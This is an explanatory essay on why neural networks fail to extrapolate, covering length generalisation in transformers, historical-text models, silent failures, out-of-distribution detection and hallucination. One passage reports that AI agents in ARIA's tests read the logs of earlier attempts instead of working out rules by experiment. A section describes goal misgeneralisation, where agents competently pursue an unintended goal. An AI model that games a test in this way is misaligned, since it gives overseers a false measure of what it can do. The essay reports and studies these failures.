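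*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 theorem by Huang and colleagues. Under an idealised training procedure, transformers are guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs for exactly those tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. These tasks include matching brackets to a fixed depth and deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, but not parity.

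The theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't give the length. Yang and colleagues asked what length is enough if a learner sees the correct label for every string up to that length and knows a limit on the program's size. They proved that no computable formula gives a sufficient length for programs that count things already counted (depth two). Such programs can check equations in whole numbers by counting symbols, with some helper symbols for products. For example, a program could accept a string only if its counts satisfy x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the program rejects every string with fewer than about two billion symbols, and a learner that sees only those strings can't distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Other equations have no solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich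 proved in 1970 that no algorithm can identify these in every case.

For transformers with fixed precision, which includes every real one, Yang and colleagues found a bound on the length of the strings needed for learning. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they proved that the worst case requires exponential growth. For example, changing the number in the rule about 1,000 a's to a million only doubles its binary digits, from ten to twenty, but the strings needed to learn the rule grow from a thousand symbols to a million.

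These results describe the hardest program of a given size, and particular tasks can be much easier. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that length generalisation occurs when short training inputs can reproduce what happens inside the transformer on long ones. Suppose a transformer decides whether a's are in the majority from their share of the string. A string of 1,000 symbols with 600 a's is outside the support, but it gives the same share, 0.6, as a string of ten symbols with six. With 501 a's, the share is 0.501. A string of ten symbols that isn't tied can't get closer to 0.5 than 0.4 or 0.6, so the model may need longer training strings to get this case right.

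Experimental results are mixed. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) seeks non-asymptotic results, which give actual lengths. Its review of earlier work finds that transformers trained from scratch succeed on some algorithmic tasks but apparently not on most. It adds that even a learner that always found the simplest fit might need impractically long training inputs. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of addition in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed on 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Length generalisation did appear when models trained on 30 digits were tested on 60, but adding data beyond some threshold made little difference. Those models are old and small, so the study is better evidence about the effect of training length than about what current models can do.

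One way around the difficulty is to split a longer problem into short pieces of work. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model solving Sudoku puzzles writes its reasoning in segments and replaces each segment with a summary before continuing. The total length of the reasoning differed by orders of magnitude between training and testing, but the segments stayed about the same length, so each pass of the network still received an input of familiar length. The paper calls this significantly simpler than length generalisation, and reports that large increases in input length remain hard to achieve reliably.

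### Learned preferences and open problems

A more practical form of the reply is that broad pretraining gives a network a good inductive bias. A person who recognises a sine wave from half a period has seen sine waves before, and a network can learn the same expectations from its data. Results on images partly support this. Transformers don't start with the convolutional network's bias towards neighbouring pixels, yet with enough training data they compete with the best convolutional networks. But a learned bias can be wrong, as it was when the forecasting model TimesFM continued a polynomial as if it were a sine wave.

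Solving an open problem looks like better evidence, because no training text can contain the solution. Harvard (2026) describes a case in mathematical physics. Andrew Strominger and two colleagues were studying amplitudes, the complex numbers that physicists use to calculate the probabilities of particle interactions. They thought a certain kind of gluon amplitude existed, although other physicists had sometimes presumed it couldn't. They had a very complicated expression for it that they couldn't simplify. ChatGPT couldn't simplify it either in spring 2025, but Strominger called a newer model "a whole new ballgame".

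Such a success rules out the idea that language models can only repeat solutions they have read. It doesn't show that the problem was outside the support of the training distribution. The product of two random 12-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in any text, but multiplying numbers is a familiar kind of problem, and so is simplifying an expression in standard notation. The physicists also supplied the conjecture and the expression. Developers often train models further by reinforcement learning, and outsiders rarely know which problems were used.

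The support of a text collection is also hard to define. Someone could type any string, so if the training distribution gives every string some tiny probability, nothing is outside the support. As with the normal distribution, the useful boundary is where similar examples become too rare to find. But "similar" then has to mean similar in whatever the model uses to solve the problem, such as a proof technique or a way of simplifying, and nobody has a complete list of those. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because a model can fail on questions well inside its training distribution.

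Researchers can control a test more closely by inventing the facts to be discovered. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA asks whether models can infer new rules or only simple consequences of what they have seen. Its tests put AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to work out by experiment. The training text doesn't contain the rules of a newly invented world, but it may contain many similar rules and the methods for finding them.

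Even the results of these tests need careful interpretation. ARIA (2026) found that, in early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. One of its two benchmarks counts only the best of three runs in each world, so an agent that works out a world's rules 30% of the time would succeed in at least one of the three runs 66% of the time. The other uses 50 runs, which also show how often an agent fails.

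### A transistor from 1930

Lsusr proposed a test that avoids much of this uncertainty. If a GPT model could produce schematics for a transistor after training only on data from 1930 or earlier, the prediction that such models can't extrapolate would be false. The Schrödinger equation dates from 1926, and the developers would be allowed to give the model correct values for the constants of nature. Lsusr argues that the rest is logic and mathematics, and predicts that GPT models will never pass the test.

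No model existed in 2021 on which anyone could have tried this. The obstacle, as the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha notes about scientific discoveries in general, is that every ordinary language model already knows them. Several groups have since trained models only on historical text:

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
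| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

Only the last of these could have read the Schrödinger equation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model's training on 260 billion tokens of English text. It proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter, the photocopier and Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but reports no results for these or for the transistor. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Lsusr's prediction therefore remains untested.

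The nearest result concerns computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave historical models a few Python functions as examples and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, but they improved slowly with more training computation. Their correct programs were all either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus.

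Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, the model could also have made a lucky edit. Letter-shifting codes are much older than 1930, so the model may have needed only to connect a familiar idea with an unfamiliar notation that it could learn from the examples.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the surprise of TypewriterLM and other historical models at descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise, measured in bits per byte, is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. An increase of 0.1 makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less likely. The historical models' surprise rose for events after their cutoff dates, while that of an ordinary modern model stayed fairly level. Talkie's surprise rose most for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled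 off. Part of the increase may come from new words and writing styles, so it doesn't measure only how well a model predicts events.

The models interpret new things through what they learned in training. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model of nineteenth-century text connected the word "computer" with calculation and then with statistics, because writers in 1875 used "computation" mostly for insurance and medical tables. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, describes a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

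Running lsusr's test on talkie wouldn't settle much yet, whether the model passed or failed. A pass might come from the training text, which includes patents. Julius Lilienfeld applied for an American patent on a field-effect transistor in 1926 and received it in January 1930. If that patent is in the training text, talkie could produce a schematic from memorized material. Later text has also leaked in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie's answers include some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although The Decoder reports that they also express doubt that such a war will happen. Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, including restricting the answers in its later training to words from historical documents, but its cutoff is thirteen years before the Schrödinger equation.

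The question can also contain part of the answer. For example, a request for a solid device that amplifies a current, as a vacuum tube does, already includes much of the idea of the transistor. Panchekha argues more generally that scientists at the time of the greatest discoveries couldn't have written a prompt that would lead to them.

A failure would be no easier to interpret, because a model that fails to design a transistor may just be weak. Talkie is small, and scanning errors in old books reduce what a model can learn from them. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning of the scanned text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at judging which answers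 fit a period, but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A failure by that model would be more informative.

### An argument that extrapolation is out of reach

Some sceptics use the limits of the universal approximation theorem to argue that machines will never match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list three restrictions. The theorem doesn't establish whether training on finite data finds the right parameters. It covers fixed functions on compact domains, while people and their surroundings keep changing. And it assumes a stable target function, which they doubt exists for human behaviour. They conclude that the theorem can't rebut their view that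 artificial general intelligence is impossible.

The first two restrictions are accurate, and they show that the theorem alone doesn't imply that machines will become intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith's positive argument also relies on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They argue that human intelligence and its environment aren't ergodic, so the situations in which a model is used will always differ from its training distribution, and a low training error doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well in them.

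They illustrate the idea with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Mean wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about half a percent of it.

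The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to learn. A single player who records 1,000 rounds sees both multipliers exactly and can estimate their probabilities to within about three percentage points. If the player infers that the two are equally likely, they can calculate the average and the median for any future round. So a non-ergodic process can still follow a fixed rule that a learner can find. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems because they lack such regularity. That may be true of some systems, but neither non-ergodicity nor the approximation theorem is evidence for it.

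The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a network will fail to extrapolate. ReLU networks trained on varied examples of a linear function can continue it correctly far outside the data, and transformers can learn some counting rules that hold for strings longer than those in training. People have no guarantee either, but Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical, so at least one physical system copes with new situations after limited experience. They reply that nobody will ever obtain a mathematical model of the whole brain. The disagreement is then about whether a machine needs such a model to respond adequately, or whether training can find a different mechanism that works.

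Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests they had seen those solutions in training. Such contamination would make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flaws in benchmarks don't prove machines incapable, and that models still make measurable but more modest progress on tests that resist contamination.

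They predict that continuously renewed tests will show that machines can't handle sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long sentences that people type into a chatbot are new. Talkie, trained on text from before anyone had built a digital computer, even wrote a few correct lines of Python. The prediction is more plausible if it refers to situations whose underlying rules resemble nothing in the training data, but testing this requires a way to measure that resemblance.

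## Why neural networks fail without a visible sign

A *silent failure* is a wrong output with no error message, no rise in measured loss and no fall in stated confidence. The ten-unit network for x² fails silently at x = 10, where it outputs 18.1 instead of 100. Other failures are easy to notice. The loss of the line fitted to x² never falls below 1/180, a network trained on 30-bit parities stays at chance level, and a program given an image of the wrong size usually stops with an error message. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user knows they didn't get an answer.

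### Why the usual warnings are missing

A neural network multiplies, adds and applies activation functions, so it gives a number for every input of the right shape. By contrast, a program that looks up an answer in a table can report that the entry is missing. A standard classifier also has no output for "none of these", so if its only classes are cats and dogs, its percentages for a photograph of a lorry still add up to 100.

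A test set drawn from the training distribution has the same gaps as the training set. Suppose the network gets one input in a million wrong. The probability that a test set of 100,000 contains no such input is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. Reducing that probability to 5% requires about three million test inputs. If the inputs the network gets wrong are outside the support of the training distribution, even a test set of that size won't contain one.

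The line's high loss is a warning that a line is the wrong kind of function. A flexible hypothesis space also removes that warning, because a large network can fit almost any pattern in the data, including one that won't hold later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training photographs and in test photographs from the same source. In use, the classifier would get photographs without the marks.

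### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

With two classes, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the gap is 0.5·t at distance t from the training data. Confidence then rises with distance, from 73% at t = 2 to 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20.

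Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers generally behave like this. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The network computes a piecewise linear function, as networks with ReLU activations, convolutions and pooling do.
- In each linear piece, no two classes have scores with identical slopes.
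- Inputs can grow without limit.

Then, for almost any input x, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as we multiply x by larger and larger numbers.

The proof follows the straight path from the origin through x. The network has finitely many linear pieces, and each is convex, so the path can't return to a piece it has left and must eventually stay in one. In that piece, every class's score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem excludes the case where the two leading classes have the same rate, because the gap between them would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this case hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

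The theorem describes how confident the network is, not whether its predictions are correct. If a straight boundary separates the two classes, near-certainty is justified for inputs far from it. If the true boundary bends somewhere beyond the data, the network is just as confident, but its predictions there can be wrong.

Images don't meet the third condition, because pixel values have a maximum. So Hein and colleagues tested images of random noise, multiplying each by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one of small colour photographs. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. Each of four classifiers was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

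Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't solve the problem. With a divisor of 4, the example above still reaches 99.995%, but at t = 80 instead of t = 20. Hein and colleagues had more success training networks to give every class equal confidence on noise images and on the nearby variations that made the network most confident. This hardly changed the test error. The share of overconfident noise images fell to 0% for the digits and 3.4% for the photographs, but only to about 50% for a classifier of house numbers. Multiplying the noise by a large enough factor still produced near-certainty, as the theorem implies.

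Some other models become less certain away from the data. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit responds to inputs near one training example, and its output fades to zero elsewhere. Far from every example, all the scores are close to zero, and a classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 10%.

A *Gaussian process* gives a standard deviation with every prediction. The user chooses how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, usually with a typical size s for the function and a length ℓ over which the correlation fades. In a common version, after one exact measurement, the standard deviation at distance d from it is

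s·√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

With s = ℓ = 1, this is 0.10 at d = 0.1, 0.80 at d = 1 and 1.00 at d = 3.

These figures are reliable only if s and ℓ are well chosen. Suppose we fit the same process to x² between 0 and 1. At x = 10 it predicts about 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the true value, 100, is a hundred standard deviations away. The stated uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but it can never exceed s. If the user assumes that the function repeats with period 1, the stated uncertainty is the same at x = 10 as at x = 0. In practice people estimate s and ℓ from the data, but measurements between 0 and 1 show only how the function varies there.

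### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Neural networks don't always become more confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. The more easily a separate classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's outputs usually came to one constant. That constant was roughly the best output for a model that ignores its input, which is 10% for each class in a classifier with ten equally common classes, or the average of the training answers in a network trained with squared error.

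Kang and colleagues found that the signal from unfamiliar inputs shrinks as it passes through the later layers, because it doesn't line up with the directions the weights respond to. The biases, which don't depend on the input, then determine most of the output.

The earlier two-weight model shows how this can be true alongside the theorem of Hein and colleagues. With the weights (1, 2) that gradient descent found, it predicts only 0.2 for (2, −0.9), which is almost perpendicular to its training input. For (2000, −900), the same input multiplied by 1,000, it predicts 200. An input in an unfamiliar direction can therefore produce a weak signal at ordinary size, even though scaling it up far enough produces a strong one.

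There are exceptions even at ordinary sizes, such as inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. Another exception occurred in a network that estimates age from face photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its outputs towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the estimated ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The drift doesn't always make a failure visible. A drop in confidence from 95% to 15% can reveal a failure if somebody checks it. But a network that outputs only an age will drift towards the average age in its training data, and that average looks like any other answer.

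### Equally good models that behave differently

The random starting weights and the order of the data help determine which of many well-fitting solutions training returns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from other distributions.

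In a standard model of an epidemic, different parameters can fit the early case numbers equally well but give very different forecasts. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. We can't tell the two epidemics apart from early case numbers, but the first peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 4.5%. If we fit the parameters by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the starting value of D.

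To look for the same thing in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. They tested all of them on ordinary photographs, on altered versions and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
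|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary images didn't predict which would do better on pixelated ones. Still, all 50 lost more than half of their accuracy on pixelated images. Most of that loss was common to all of them, and the seed accounts for only a few points of it.

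Models that score about equally well on a standard test can still differ in ways that matter. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models had similar accuracy on standard test images. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types in the training data, but on images from a fifth type, one model's probabilities were clearly less reliable than the other's. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. All did about equally well on the usual test, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

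Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found an even larger contrast in a current speech recogniser built on a language model. They adapted it six times to the same 460 hours of clear recordings, from identical weights, changing only the seed. Across the six runs, the share of wrong words varied by 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run that did best on the clear recordings did worst on Common Voice.

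A repeat with a larger model and three seeds gave 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the run-to-run differences in how well the system served different groups of speakers, but didn't remove them. Making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one didn't reduce them. The study covers only one family of models, in English, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

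### Errors too rare to sample

Silent errors can also lie inside the support, close to ordinary inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied such errors with a task whose right answer is known for every input. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

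A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. It made no errors on ten million new points from each sphere. Yet Gilmer and colleagues found errors by starting at a random point and moving along the sphere in the direction that raised the loss. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

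A simpler network shows how a wrong boundary can pass such a test. With the activation z² and no hidden biases, the boundary between its two answers is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right everywhere exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1.

Suppose half of the α's are 1.1 and the other half 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average α, 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. This is below 1, so the network classifies the point correctly. On the outer sphere, the sum is close to 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, and the network is right again. But a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with α = 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, so the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. Random sampling will almost never produce such a point.

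Gilmer and colleagues trained this kind of network on a million examples and got a similar result. It made no errors on 20 million new points, although well over half of its 500 coefficients were wrong (the paper gives 325 in the text and 394 in a caption). When they started training from a correct boundary, they could find errors again after 1,000 steps, even though the average loss had kept falling. Training increased the network's average confidence, and this moved some coefficients out of the correct range.

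They also proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error can't be much more than q/√500, where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles it.

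Errors of this kind aren't inevitable. When the simpler network trained on an unlimited supply of new points, all of its coefficients were correct. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the ReLU network either, though some may exist. Real data also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example in which, if each class is concentrated in a small region, there is a classifier that is quite robust to small changes in the input, though training still has to find it.

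### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions, and reinforcement learning trains it to collect reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in new situations. In *capability misgeneralisation*, it acts incompetently, like a robot that falls over. In *goal misgeneralisation*, its behaviour competently advances a goal other than the intended one.

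Suppose a game rewards an agent for reaching a coin, and every training level has the coin at the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" then earn the same reward on every level, so the reward can't determine which rule the agent learns. If a new level has the coin on the left, an agent that learned the second rule avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong end. Someone who watched only how well it moved would see nothing wrong. In real use, the reward often isn't measured, so no drop in score shows the failure.

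*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated such failures with agents trained on Procgen, a set of games whose varied levels are generated by a program. Despite this variety, the agents failed when the games changed slightly. Making the training levels more diverse could reduce the problem, because the agents could then learn to distinguish the reward from things that usually accompany it.

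Better planning doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent predicts the effects of its actions more accurately but still evaluates them wrongly, it will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how the training objective affects whether an agent learns the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is on the left in one training level out of 1,000 and on the right in the rest. An agent that always goes right earns 99.9% of the highest possible average reward, so training that only roughly maximises the average may well stop there. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. On the rare level, this agent's regret is the whole reward, so training that minimises the largest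 regret would rule out this behaviour.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average performance, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they didn't always find the agents that the theory describes. These methods also need training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, which someone has to think to include.

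### Confident errors in language models

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They explain such errors by comparing the writing of true statements with an easier task, which is to classify given statements as valid or not. Half of the statements to classify are valid and come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

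share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share it misclassifies − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold is from the true probability. They argue that δ is usually small after pretraining.

For example, suppose the model has no information about anyone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each probability is slightly below the threshold, so the model classifies every statement as an error and misclassifies half of them. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the share of dates the model would get wrong.

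This model's probabilities are as well calibrated as they can be, since each date gets 1/365. But the program picks one date and prints it, and the sentence "Her birthday is 7 March" doesn't show that probability. The failure is therefore invisible in the text, though someone who can inspect the probabilities can see it.

Models do have information about many birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate after pretraining to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood.

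Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports the same incentive in most current benchmarks. It adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so training on their ratings can make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate.

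There is evidence that the models' own probabilities can help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that when they give answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of those answers are right. These findings are weaker evidence about open questions, where the model isn't given a list of possible answers.

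### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Silent failures can be reduced by adding a program that detects inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can withhold an answer or pass the input to a person. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Hein and colleagues tested this on their classifier of small photographs, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The detector also accepted 78% of images of house numbers, which the classifier had never trained on. Their training on noise reduced this to 12%. But for photographs of other kinds of objects, which look more like the training images, the share stayed at 71%.

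Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when trained only on familiar ones, though they note that some of these conditions may not hold in practice. If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, perfect detection is impossible because the same input can come from either.

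Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that having no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough either. For example, familiar inputs may come from the whole interval between 0 and 1, or only from a billion separate points in it, with unfamiliar inputs between those points. A sample of 1,000 familiar inputs looks practically the same in both cases.

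Detection becomes learnable if the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept every input closer than τ to some training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms, where it rejects a familiar input, become rarer as the examples accumulate. If the familiar region is also bounded, some fixed number of examples is enough to reach any given false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution.

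That number can be enormous. Suppose the familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional unit cube evenly and τ is 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 takes up about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube, so the detector needs billions of examples before it accepts even half of the new familiar inputs. Practical detectors avoid this by measuring distances between a network's internal values instead of raw inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that these detectors work reasonably well because real data and the usual tests have favourable properties, such as a clear separation. This doesn't establish how well they work on unfamiliar inputs that no test included.

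An engineer can train an *ensemble*, which is several networks with different seeds, and distrust an output if the networks disagree. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that this is effective, and the results from their own 50 classifiers are consistent with it. On average, two of the classifiers disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

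But networks with the same inductive bias can give nearly the same wrong answer. At x = 10, the outputs of the hand-built networks for x² with 10, 100 and 1,000 units differ by less than one, and all are wrong by more than 80.

Repeated samples from one language model can agree even when the task is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs did the same thing in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. In those cases, the programs all followed one reading of the description, so comparing them didn't reveal that other readings were possible.

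The remaining option is to let the network abstain and to reward abstention correctly. Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%. Kalai and colleagues want the main language-model tests to stop penalising "I don't know" because the penalty encourages guessing.

Kang and colleagues then trained one network to predict the points for each choice. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores its input should predict 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points for any class and 0 for abstaining. As the test images became less familiar, the network's predictions drifted towards these values and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier did about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained on the others, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training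 data. The method depends on predictions drifting towards these values, so it may not work for inputs that push them away, such as deliberately altered images.
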